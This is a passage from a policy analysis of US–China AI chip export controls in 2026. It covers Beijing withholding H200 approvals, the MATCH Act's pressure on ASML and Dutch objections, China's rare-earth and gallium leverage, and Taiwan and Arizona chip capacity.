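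IFP also projected that American companies would obtain 31 times as much compute as Chinese ones in 2026 if the United States banned all AI chip exports to China and stopped all smuggling. Selling China the B30A, a proposed chip with half the performance of Nvidia's B300 at about half the price, would reduce the ratio to below four. The 31-fold projection was optimistic, since IFP calculated that smuggling 4% of American output would lower the ratio to between 11 and 12.

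The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, doubts that China would stay dependent for long. The think tank's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) predicts that Chinese companies would stockpile American parts, study them and switch to domestic ones as soon as they could.

These arguments depend on whether demand or factory capacity limits Huawei's sales. In 2026 factory capacity is clearly the limit, since Huawei cannot meet demand even after raising its prices. Nvidia's sales in China could still slow Huawei a little, because they would lower the price Huawei can charge, leaving it less to invest, and reduce the number of programmers who have to make its software work.

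### How fast would substitution have to be?

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much faster China would have to move for strict controls to backfire. Suppose a strict control denies China 80% of the AI chips it wants each year, until Chinese companies can replace them all after eight years. A loose control denies only 30%, and because the incentive is weaker, full replacement takes twelve years:

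- **Strict control:** 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 years' worth of chips
- **Loose control:** 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 years' worth of chips

The strict control denies China more unless it cuts the time China needs for full replacement from twelve years to less than 3.6 / 0.8 = 4.5 years.

Real substitution is gradual, which can change the result. If the strict control's effect shrinks steadily from 80% to zero over the eight years, it removes only 3.2 years' worth. The loose control removes more than that, 3.6 years' worth, if its 30% effect holds for all twelve years, but only 1.8 if its effect also shrinks steadily to zero.

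If demand grows by 25% a year, the loose control denies slightly more chips in total, though not a larger share of each year's demand, because it lasts four years longer and demand is highest in those years. But if the AI race ends in year three, only the chips denied by then matter. Over those three years, the strict control denies 2.4 years' worth of demand and the loose one 0.9. People who expect AI to advance very fast therefore have a good reason to prefer strict controls, even if they accept that controls speed up substitution.

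The calculation also covers only the period before China can supply itself. After that, Chinese companies could sell chips to the rest of the world, and Washington could no longer threaten to cut China off in a crisis. A country that still bought most of its chips from Nvidia would remain vulnerable to that threat.

### What changed after 2022?

China was trying to replace foreign chips long before the controls. FDD points to the national chip fund that Beijing set up in 2014 and to Made in China 2025, an industrial plan published in 2015. ITIF gives the size of the fund's three rounds as 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion ($47.5 billion) in 2024. The second round was 47% larger than the first and the third 69% larger than the second, so the growth was only somewhat faster after the main controls. (The 2019 round is an imperfect baseline, because the United States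 restricted Huawei that year.)

According to American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), the controls forced some Chinese chipmakers to seriously consider local machines. Before October 2022, Chinese chipmakers had avoided them because they had to compete with foreign factories that used better ones. The memory maker YMTC has worked without American equipment since 2022. CXMT has done so since January 2025, which made CXMT an important testing ground for Chinese toolmakers. *Innovation under Pressure* forecasts that by 2028 every new Chinese factory could run with half its machines made in China, even without government support.

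A chip factory needs every kind of chipmaking machine, so a Chinese factory that gets half its machines from domestic suppliers is still exposed to export controls until every kind has a Chinese replacement. Lithography machines will probably be the last to get one.

Beijing has also changed what it funds. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* reports that until recently the government spent mostly on manufacturing and assumed that Chinese companies could import the technology. It now spends far more on research. A separate state venture fund, launched in late 2025, could raise up to 1 trillion yuan ($144 billion) for chips, AI and other technologies, and its investments can take fifteen to twenty years to produce a return.

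Chinese companies also responded by buying from suppliers outside the United States. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (*Securing Technological Leadership?*, 2024) note that Chinese firms under American controls bought more lithography machines from ASML until the Dutch government restricted those sales too.

The controls may have sped up China's development of chipmaking machines but slowed its production of advanced chips. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) argues that without the controls, SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 and probably bought many more. It could then have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. The controls have also kept Chinese companies interested in Nvidia, because SMIC cannot make enough of the Chinese alternatives.

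### Evidence from earlier controls

The best evidence that controls can stimulate innovation comes from an American rule from 2007. BIS proposed to restrict 77 categories of product with possible military uses in China, then dropped 18. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. This method, difference-in-differences, measures how much more one group changed than the other, so anything that affected both equally cancels out.

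Imports of the restricted products from the United States fell by about 90%, and total imports of those products fell by 55%, so other foreign sellers did not make up for the loss. The affected firms raised their research spending by 49% and their patent applications by 41%. The Chinese companies that supplied them with restricted products more than quadrupled their patent applications related to those products.

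The comparison has a weakness because BIS kept controls on the most militarily relevant products, which the Chinese government may have been promoting anyway. Patents are also a poor measure of whether anyone built a working replacement.

Studies conflict on whether the Entity List, which restricts named companies, slows Chinese innovation. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) matched listed Chinese firms with similar unlisted ones and found that listing reduced patents by 9.9%, or 14% after adjusting for quality. The whole decline came from firms that had worked with American inventors. But *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025) found that listing increased patents and research spending among companies on China's stock exchanges between 2017 and 2022.

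Different samples probably explain part of the disagreement. A change in where companies file patents may also explain part of it. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) finds that Chinese patent applications in the United States fell by 9% to 40% relative to applications at the European and world patent offices. A company that has lost its American customers has less reason to patent in the United States, even if it invents as much as before.

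The evidence on suppliers is more consistent. Cao and colleagues found a modest rise in patents in the fields that supply technology to the restricted ones, and Liu and colleagues found a much larger effect in the same direction. In the chip industry, these suppliers make machines and materials, so the findings fit what American Affairs describes.

Targeted firms can invent more and still do badly. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) found in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* that listing reduced a firm's revenue by 58%, its assets by 36% and its workforce by 33%. It had no significant effect on solvency, so the typical firm shrank but survived.

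None of these studies measures how many years a control cuts from the time to full replacement, which the calculation above requires. Most of the products restricted in 2007 were also much easier to copy than an EUV machine, so an equally energetic response in advanced chipmaking could still take far longer to succeed.

### What the controls cost American companies

Crosignani and colleagues studied 156 American companies with Chinese customers that BIS had put on its export-control lists. The targeted Chinese firms found new Chinese suppliers. The American suppliers' share prices fell about 2.5% more than expected around the announcements, a loss in market value of $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion in total. Their revenue and employment fell too. They also dropped Chinese customers that the government had not targeted, probably for fear of breaking the rules by accident,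 and did not make up the loss with new customers elsewhere in the next three years.

A complete break with China would cost American chip companies much more. ITIF estimated that they would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year and cut research by $14 billion, or 24%. Companies in mainland China would gain only $9 billion of the lost sales, while South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese companies would gain $62 billion. Strict American controls would therefore mainly benefit competitors in allied countries, unless those countries' governments adopted the same controls.

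So far, the companies affected by the October 2022 controls have not shown the damage to research that ITIF's argument predicts. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* finds that they increased their research spending and patents more than similar unaffected companies. CSIS suggests that booming demand for AI chips is the reason. The same companies might have spent even more with Chinese revenue, so the finding doesn't show that controls are harmless. ITIF's argument would also be much stronger if the shortage of chips ended and Nvidia could no longer replace Chinese customers so easily.

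### Beijing turns down the H200

The strategy of keeping China dependent on American chips faced its hardest test in 2026. After the United States agreed to license H200 exports to China, Beijing let in very few of the chips.

The number of Nvidia H200s that China was letting in shrank during 2026. Wang and Delach report that early in the year the Chinese government authorised 400,000 for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and considered requiring buyers to take a quota of Chinese chips with every order. By July, total approvals looked likely to stay below 200,000, according to reporting cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Officials wanted companies to use the H200s for training and Chinese chips for running finished models. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 more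 sat in Hong Kong.

Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not say why the company had stopped shipping these chips or whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne. Nvidia has left Chinese data centre revenue out of its quarterly forecast (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

Chinese companies still wanted the chips. By the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. That is over $100,000 per chip, including its share of the rest of the server. Nvidia charges about $27,000 for the chip alone.

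Wang and Delach read Chinese state media and policy commentary to find out why Beijing held back. The writers feared that Washington would cut off supplies again, as it had with the H20 in April 2025. They worried that imports would take customers from Chinese chipmakers, and that Nvidia's chips might contain hidden ways to track or disable them, which Nvidia denies. They also objected to relying on CUDA, a reliance that Huang had presented to Washington as a reason to sell.

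This is strong evidence against the idea that the United States can keep China dependent simply by offering good chips. The Chinese government also has to let its companies buy them, and it was willing to leave those companies short of compute. IFP correctly expected Beijing to protect demand for Huawei's chips, but it also expected import restrictions to be brief or limited because China needed the compute. A year later, the restrictions were still keeping out most of the H200s.

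One reasonable reply from supporters of sales is that the test came too late. Beijing's distrust grew partly out of American reversals, and China might have stayed dependent if the United States had sold it chips steadily since 2022. Nobody can rule this out, though China's plans of 2014 and 2015 make it less likely.

The other reply is that China still depends on Nvidia more than the H200 figures suggest. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, weaker Nvidia graphics cards that comply with the export rules, worth over $35 billion at list price. If Beijing lets the cards in, a lot of Chinese AI will keep running on CUDA. Smuggled and rented Nvidia chips also keep Chinese developers on CUDA, so the leaks that weaken the export controls probably also slow China's switch to its own chips.

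### Does China make 90% of its own AI chips?

TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) expects Chinese products to take nearly 90% of the country's market for high-end AI chips in 2026. Critics of the controls can read this as proof that the controls gave Huawei the market, though supporters can reply that 90% of a market short of chips is still not many chips.

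The figure depends heavily on which foreign chips count. Chinese designers will produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. The table compares that output with different amounts of foreign compute, using rounded estimates of 90,000 licensed H200s and 650,000 H100-equivalents of smuggled chips:

| Foreign chips counted | H100-equivalents | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s sold | 90,000 | 92% |
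| Smuggled chips as well | 740,000 | 60% |
| The H200s held in Hong Kong as well | 1.34 million | 45% |
| Only the 2 million H200s that Chinese buyers had ordered by January | 2 million | 35% |

The first row is close to TrendForce's estimate, although TrendForce may be measuring units or revenue instead of compute. Chinese output is the same in every row, so the share mostly reflects what the two governments allow Nvidia to sell and is a poor measure of how much China can make. It also overstates what the Chinese industry can make on its own, because more than 40% of the compute in this year's Ascend chips depends on foreign memory.

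Unmet demand is a better test of substitution. Chinese companies ordered 2 million H200s, nearly twice as many chips as Chinese designers will produce this year. The first controls on AI chips took effect in October 2022, so the 4.5 years in the calculation above would end in April 2027. China will not have replaced Nvidia by then, so strict chip controls are the better option under that calculation.

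The choice is closer for lithography. IFP wants to stop all exports of the immersion DUV machines that China needs for advanced AI chips. If a ban began in early 2027, the 4.5 years would run out in mid-2031, only about a year before the earliest date in AI Futures Project's forecast for 7 nm chips made at scale on Chinese machines. A ban would give SMIC a strong reason to help Chinese toolmakers fix their machines. SMIC would also keep the ASML machines it has already bought, so a ban would deny it much less than 80% of its capacity in the first years.

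## What can allied governments and China withhold?

The United States needs Dutch and Japanese help to keep lithography machines out of China, because the machines come from those two countries. Both governments can refuse American requests, and agreeing hurts them both. China can also withhold supplies, mainly refined minerals whose loss would disrupt American and allied factories within weeks.

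### How the Netherlands came to block EUV

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to send an EUV machine to a Chinese chipmaker. American officials looked for a way to block the sale under US law, but American parts made up less than 25% of the machine's value, the threshold in the de minimis test. They then lobbied the Dutch government, which let the licence expire in mid-2019. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) describes this as a last-minute block under heavy American pressure.

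Chinese chipmakers then turned to immersion DUV machines, which they could still buy freely. In January 2023 the United States persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict some of these machines too. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July, and Dutch rules on ASML's better immersion machines followed in September. In October the United States, acting alone, set the de minimis share at zero for two older ASML models bound for advanced Chinese factories. A year later the Dutch government took over licensing of those models so that ASML would apply to it instead of the US government.

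The restrictions still allowed Chinese companies to buy many DUV machines. IO+ reports that they spent more than $13 billion on them between 2024 and early 2026. *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy CTS that Chinese companies now have 343 of ASML's immersion machines.

### What the allies lose by complying

China made up 29.1% of ASML's sales in 2025. (Other sources give figures from 27% to nearly a third, probably because some count only machines and others include servicing.) *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the company expects about 20% for 2026. China's share fell mainly because other customers bought more. In 2025, China brought in about €9.5 billion of ASML's €32.7 billion in total sales. Total sales in the third quarter of 2026 were €11.66 billion, and 20% of that is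 €2.3 billion, or €9.3 billion over a year.

That makes the loss easier to bear than it would have been in 2023. According to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026), ASML has begun discussing orders for 2030. But a government is still reluctant to give up €9 billion of annual exports, even if the exporter has many customers waiting.

Japan could withhold more kinds of product, including photoresist, Tokyo Electron's wafer-coating tracks and Nikon's immersion machines. Tokyo Electron made about two-fifths of its sales in China in the year to March 2025, a larger share than ASML's.

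Japan also has more to fear from Beijing. Relations have been bad since November 2025, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan's military could intervene if China attacked Taiwan. In June 2026 China put 20 Japanese organisations on its export control list and 20 more on a watchlist (Hsiao (2026), in *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists*). In September it began to demand deposits of up to 99.2% from importers of Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas that chipmakers use to deposit thin films (Chan and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*). Japan leads the world in the ultrapure grade, so the deposits raise costs for China's own chipmakers, which Beijing evidently accepts in order to help Chinese suppliers of the gas.

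South Korea can withhold high-bandwidth memory, and doing so costs Samsung and SK Hynix little during the memory shortage. The companies are more worried about their factories in China. Samsung makes much of its storage memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes much of its DRAM in Wuxi. These factories need American permission to bring in new machines, which the US government has granted only for 2026. South Korea is therefore vulnerable to both the American and Chinese governments at the same sites.

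### The MATCH Act

Many in Congress think the allies have had long enough to catch up with American rules. In April 2026 members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 36 to 8.

The bill contains a legal definition of a chokepoint. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) tells officials to list the chipmaking equipment that China and a few other countries do not make in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. All immersion DUV machines go on the list, however imprecise. So do tools for etching the vertical connections in stacked chips, which HBM needs. The procedure after that has three steps:

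1. **Allies get 150 days.** They must stop selling listed machines to China. They must also stop selling or servicing almost any chipmaking equipment at factories connected to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT, YMTC or any Chinese toolmaker.
2. **The administration can add up to 90 days, once.** It has to certify that an ally is taking concrete steps to comply.
3. **American law takes over.** If an ally still hasn't complied, BIS must claim jurisdiction over that country's machines, restrict the American parts inside them, or both.

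If the bill became law on 20 December 2026, the first deadline would fall on 19 May 2027 and the extended one on 17 August. The bill exempts factories in China that foreign companies already own and run, which protects Samsung and SK Hynix.

Withholding servicing would hurt China soonest, because the machines already in its factories need constant calibration and new parts. American toolmakers already have to refuse this work at advanced Chinese factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron are still allowed to do it. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* cites experts who think all the machines could stop working within a year of a servicing ban.

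ChinaTalk is less sure, because most of the engineers who service the machines are Chinese and live in China, so the factories could hire them. Parts would be harder to replace. The laser in a DUV machine wears out, and the usual suppliers are ASML's Californian subsidiary Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might supply lasers instead, though nobody knows how well. Without usable lasers, advanced Chinese chipmaking could stop for years.

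A full servicing ban may not survive the negotiations. Faisal reports that lawmakers softened it in early December, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines. A ban written into law would leave the president no discretion, whereas a licence requirement would give him one more thing to trade with Beijing. Presidents would also have an economic reason to grant the licences. CXMT and YMTC depend on ASML's machines, and CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that disrupting them would raise memory prices worldwide during a shortage.

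The MATCH Act may not make it into this year's defence bill. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (8 December 2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considered the act too broad and thought it might be delayed until the following year.

The House text of the act, as introduced, expires after five years, so it doesn't support ChinaTalk's claim that the act would make these controls almost impossible to change. A law signed in December 2026 would lapse in December 2031, just before the earliest date in AI Futures Project's forecast for 7 nm chips made at scale on Chinese machines. Congress would have to renew the act just when toolmakers could most plausibly argue that China no longer needed their machines.

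### Dutch objections

The Dutch government has openly opposed the bill. Its foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that if the bill passed, the Netherlands would formally ask Washington not to enforce it. Prime Minister Rob Jetten plans to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has backed the Dutch, saying that allies must agree on controls rather than have them imposed. Japan faces the same deadline, but the Dutch have objected most loudly.

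Jetten also said that lithography is one of the few technologies for which both the United States and China depend on Europe. In Jetten's view, if Washington decides who may buy ASML's machines, Europe loses its best source of leverage as well as the sales.

ASML argues that a ban would push China to build its own machines faster. In October its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that Chinese lithography companies had made little progress and lacked drive, according to Caixin. The two claims are consistent, since ASML's sales to China weaken that drive, but both also serve ASML's interest in continuing to sell there. Representative John Moolenaar, one of the bill's sponsors, told a Dutch newspaper that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build up its industry and then push ASML out of the market regardless.

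### Can American law replace consent?

American rules have twice led Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers to restrict sales to Chinese customers, though their own governments had passed no equivalent rules. TSMC dropped Huawei in 2020, and Samsung and SK Hynix stopped official HBM sales to China at the end of 2024.

In 1982, the Reagan administration tried and failed to stop a gas pipeline from the Soviet Union to Western Europe by ordering American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on it. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the order a few months later. ChinaTalk recounts this case but argues that the MATCH Act would go better, because Washington has negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese for years, so the act would not come as a surprise, and because it threatens the profits of a few companies, whereas Europeans saw the pipeline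 as vital to their energy security.

ASML would probably obey American restrictions. A 1996 EU law forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, yet most large ones left Iran after the United States restored its sanctions in 2018, because they could not risk losing the American market. ASML has even more at stake, since it makes its light sources in California.

Washington can't credibly threaten ASML with the heaviest penalty, a cutoff from American technology, because ASML could then not build the EUV machines that Intel, Micron and TSMC's Arizona factories need. Fines or an order to Cymer not to supply lasers for machines in China are more realistic. According to IO+, Chinese decrees of 2026 let Beijing punish a foreign company severely if it drops a contract because another country's sanctions require it to. ASML could therefore end up breaking either American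 or Chinese law whatever it did.

American law also can't make Dutch customs officers look for smuggled spare parts. BIS would need their help or far more staff of its own, but CSIS reports that BIS has been losing experienced negotiators and cutting back its contacts with foreign governments.

The Netherlands and Japan seem able to restrict products outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agrees on lists of sensitive exports. In 2023, both introduced controls that Wassenaar had not agreed to. Agreement was very unlikely, since Russia is a member and decisions need every member's consent. CSIS overstates the legal obstacle when it says the two countries cannot restrict such products, but it is right that new controls take political effort in both.

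How much consent matters also depends on the product. Suppose every government has a 5% chance each year of dropping a control, which leaves it a 60% chance of keeping the control for ten years:

- **EUV:** ASML needs both a Dutch and an American licence, so China gets a machine only if both governments give way. The chance of that is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so the control has an 84% chance of lasting.
- **Immersion DUV without American jurisdiction:** China can buy from ASML or Nikon, so the control fails if either the Netherlands or Japan gives way. It has a 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% chance of lasting.

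Governments influence each other, which would bring the two figures closer together. Still, the difference explains why supporters of the MATCH Act care so much about jurisdiction. The Act would give a second government the power to block exports of immersion DUV tools, as is already the case for EUV.

### Pax Silica and the fear of dependence

The United States has also tried a gentler approach. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership meant to secure the whole AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia signed the founding declaration with the United States. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026. The Netherlands, home to the chip-equipment maker ASML, took part in the launch but did not sign at the time.

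The declaration isn't binding and doesn't require members to match American export controls. It is mostly useful for coordinating investment, for example in mines and refineries outside China. That investment could make the allies less vulnerable to Chinese pressure and so more willing to restrict exports, but this is a slow and indirect way to get their consent.

Membership also doesn't protect a country from American controls. Singapore signed the declaration in December 2025, but the November 2026 rule singled it out as a high-risk destination for advanced AI chips. The AI Diffusion Rule would similarly have put quotas on seventeen EU members, including Poland, while letting the other ten buy chips almost freely.

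These episodes give allies a reason to wonder what would happen to them if the United States achieved lasting dominance. Their companies use Nvidia chips and rent American cloud services, and Washington has shown that it will ration both. ChinaTalk lists other grievances, including American threats to annex Greenland and the loss of access to Anthropic's Fable model, and concludes that a dispute over lithography would be minor by comparison. One could equally conclude that these grievances have left allies less willing to tolerate such a dispute.

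### Are China's minerals a chokepoint?

China leads in refining 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with about 70% of capacity on average, according to an International Energy Agency finding cited in *The Burn and the Choke* (Camba, 2026). Its share is higher for some minerals whose exports it has restricted. It refines about 90% of rare earths, a group of seventeen metals used in strong magnets and other products, and nearly all of the heavier ones, such as dysprosium and terbium. It also produces about 99% of newly refined gallium, which chipmakers use for radar, lasers and power electronics. Its share of germanium, used in infrared lenses and optical fibre, is closer to 60%, and smelters and recyclers in Canada and Belgium are alternative suppliers.

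The supply of rare earths and gallium is nearly as concentrated as that of EUV. China also has greater legal reach than the United States, because a single government controls the whole supply and needs nobody's consent. Good substitutes are scarce too. Dysprosium keeps the magnets in car motors strong when they get hot, and a car maker can't redesign a motor in a month to do without it.

Minerals are a weak long-term chokepoint because other countries can replace Chinese supplies relatively quickly. Western chemists developed the main refining methods decades ago, and other countries have plenty of ore. They lacked a reason to build refineries because Chinese supplies were cheap and reliable and the work is dirty. Camba lists new projects in Australia, Canada, Norway, Japan and the United States that could greatly weaken China's position by the early 2030s. Supplies of light rare earths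 can grow quickly, but heavy ones will take longer because they are harder to separate and the markets are small.

Buyers can also stockpile minerals, which they cannot do with next year's chips. American manufacturers use only about 19 tonnes of gallium a year. Even at $2,000 a kilogram, that would cost $38 million, so a five-year reserve would cost less than $200 million. The hard part is buying the gallium before a ban. In February 2026 the US government announced Project Vault, a mineral reserve worth about $12 billion. Smuggling also helps with some metals. After China banned exports of antimony to the United States in December 2024, American buyers got some antimony through Thailand and Mexico.

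AI chips are mostly silicon and copper and contain very little rare earth material. The chip industry uses rare earths in its manufacturing equipment, in the magnets that move wafers inside lithography machines and the yttrium coatings that protect etching chambers. Withholding rare earths gives China leverage mainly by hurting carmakers, weapons makers and other industries that can put pressure on a government.

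### The confrontation of 2025

China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023. In December 2024, a day after Washington announced its controls on HBM, Beijing banned exports of both to the United States. In April 2025 it responded to new American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. This requirement forced Ford to stop a factory in Chicago for a week in May.

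The second round began on 29 September 2025, when BIS issued its affiliates rule. The rule extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed ones, and it immediately covered thousands of companies.

One of them was Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen. BIS had listed its Chinese owner, Wingtech, the year before. The Dutch government already worried that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive was moving the company's technology and money to China. On 30 September it used a 1952 law to give itself a veto over Nexperia's decisions, and an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive a week later. CSIS attributes the intervention partly to American pressure over the affiliates rule.

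Beijing responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's factory in southern China, which packaged about 70% of the company's chips. The chips are simple and cost a few cents each, and other companies make similar ones. But a car contains hundreds of them, and a manufacturer needs months to approve a replacement. Honda shut down production in Mexico. The Dutch government suspended its order in November, but the fight over the company continued into 2026.

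The Nexperia case casts doubt on the idea that advanced technology gives the most leverage. China did more damage in three weeks by withholding cheap chips packaged there than the lack of EUV machines has done to any Chinese factory in as short a time.

On 9 October, ten days after the affiliates rule, China announced its broadest controls yet. It added five rare earths to its list and claimed jurisdiction over foreign-made goods, much as the United States does. A foreign product would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value. A $70 million lithography machine, for example, would need one if it contained $70,000 worth. Beijing said it would decide case by case on exports used to make chips at 14 nm and below, so the rule was aimed partly at the chip industry.

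Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. On 30 October he and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed on a truce. China suspended the October rules for a year, and soon afterwards suspended its ban on gallium and germanium exports to the United States. The United States halved one of its tariffs and suspended the affiliates rule. China's April 2025 licensing requirements and the American controls on EUV, HBM and the best AI chips stayed in place.

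Washington withdrew a new export control 42 days after announcing it, under pressure from a Chinese mineral embargo that had not fully taken effect. This is the clearest evidence that China can limit American controls. But Beijing only stopped an expansion and did not get any of the main chip controls removed.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended the suspension of the affiliates rule by two months, from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. Such a short extension suggests that the two governments are still bargaining over what should replace the truce.

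Beijing has reacted more mildly to the November 2026 rule on rented compute. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion", said it went against the two countries' understandings, and promised that China would do what was necessary, according to the state-run People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Guo named no countermeasure, although regulations of April 2026 allow China to retaliate against foreign laws that reach beyond their own borders. China may be waiting for the outcome of the truce talks, or for the MATCH Act.

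### Which side can hold out longer?

The two sides' weapons differ in how soon they hurt as well as in how long they last:

| What is withheld | By whom | When it hurts | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Netherlands, US | Over years | 2037–2044, for 5 nm chips at scale |
| New immersion DUV machines | Netherlands, Japan | Over years, as China wants more factories | 2032–2038, for 7 nm chips at scale |
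| Parts and servicing for DUV machines | Netherlands, Japan, US | Within about a year | Engineers at once; lasers uncertain |
| HBM | South Korea, US | Once stockpiles run out | Years |
| Heavy rare earths | China | Within weeks or months | Early 2030s or later |
| Light rare earths and gallium | China | Within months | A few years |
| Packaging of simple chips | China | Within weeks | Months |

Camba argues that the chip controls will stay effective longer than China's rare-earth restrictions, because each time China cuts off minerals, prices jump, governments pay for new refineries, and the next embargo works less well. After China restricted supplies to Japan in 2010, prices rose as much as tenfold and the Japanese government invested in mines and processing abroad. Camba thinks the chip controls get stronger with use, because American chips keep improving and Chinese customers who buy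 the weaker versions help pay for the research.

Later events undercut the part about Chinese customers, since Beijing kept out most of the H200s that Washington was willing to license. Camba also argues that an embargo hurts China's own manufacturers, and points to a 40% rise in the Chinese price of one rare-earth oxide in August 2025. But metal that can't leave a country should become cheaper there. A more likely cause of the rise is that the American mine at Mountain Pass had stopped sending its ore to China that spring.

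Even with a determined government and plenty of money, Japan took a decade or so after the first embargo to reduce China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90% to about 60%. Fifteen years after that embargo, China still refined about nine-tenths of the world's supply and could successfully use the same tactic against the United States. Governments tend to lose interest in expensive refineries once cheap Chinese metal returns, but they may do better this time because more of them are frightened at once.

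CSIS makes the best contrary case, arguing that if embargoes push their targets to build substitutes, chip controls must do so too, and each new restriction shortens the time during which Western machines are indispensable. It concludes that the United States should sell China more technology to preserve its leverage. That seems too strong, since leverage is worth little if using it means losing it. But chip controls and other embargoes do create the same incentive to build substitutes, and Camba's reasons for treating chips as an exception rest mostly on lithography.

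Camba is probably right about EUV. Even a slow Western effort should produce dysprosium at scale before China produces EUV machines at scale. For immersion DUV machines, the timelines are close enough that either side could be first.

Outlasting the other side matters less if the contest is short. Until about 2030, China can stop allied car factories within weeks by withholding minerals, while most American controls take years to have their full effect. China only needs to make each new control painful enough for Washington to trade it away, as Washington did with the affiliates rule. If AI advances as fast as supporters of strict controls expect, the race will be decided during the years when China's minerals are hardest to replace.

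## What would happen if Taiwan's chip production stopped?

If Taiwan's chip factories stopped, American companies would get very few new AI chips for a year or more, but the chips they already own would keep running. China would keep its own, much smaller production. The American lead in computing power would therefore shrink slowly.

### How much of an AI chip comes from Taiwan?

TSMC makes more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to the Global Taiwan Institute (2026). Its share of AI chips is even higher. Domino Theory, an online magazine about Taiwan, reports that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all depend on TSMC for their current AI chips. The main exception is Huawei, whose new dies come from SMIC in mainland China.

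TSMC has begun making a few of these chips in the United States. *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026) reports that TSMC's Arizona factory produced some of the first dies for Nvidia's GB300 in July 2026. The dies still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, so a stoppage there would delay American-made dies too.

Advanced packaging is also scarcer than advanced logic production. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12% of the world's advanced logic dies. To keep making AI chips without Taiwan, American companies would need to replace only a fraction of Taiwan's logic production but nearly all of its packaging.

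### What can Arizona, Intel and Samsung make?

| TSMC plant in Arizona | Process | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| First factory | 4 nm | Since late 2024 |
| Second factory | 3 nm | Second half of 2027 |
| Third factory | 2 nm and 1.6 nm | By 2030 |
| First packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Reportedly by 2028 |

Most of these dates come from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), and the packaging date comes from Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026). TSMC began work on the fifth factory on 4 December 2026 without saying when it would open.

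TSMC's first Arizona factory is already large enough to matter. TSMC says only that the site will produce tens of thousands of wafers a month, but GeekRadar reports that Apple is getting more than 100 million chips from Arizona in 2026. If those chips average 100 mm² and 90% of them work, each wafer supplies about 580. Apple alone would then need roughly 14,000 wafers a month, so 20,000 is a reasonable guess for all customers combined.

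Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a 4 nm process, so in an emergency the factory could make them instead. A wafer has room for about 64 dies of 800 mm². If 45% of them work, that is enough for 14 B200s, which have two logic dies each:

20,000 wafers × 12 months × 14 = 3.4 million B200s a year

That equals 7.7 million H100-equivalents, a third of Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's output in 2026. The assumed yield may be too low, because Nvidia can sell dies with small defects as slower chips.

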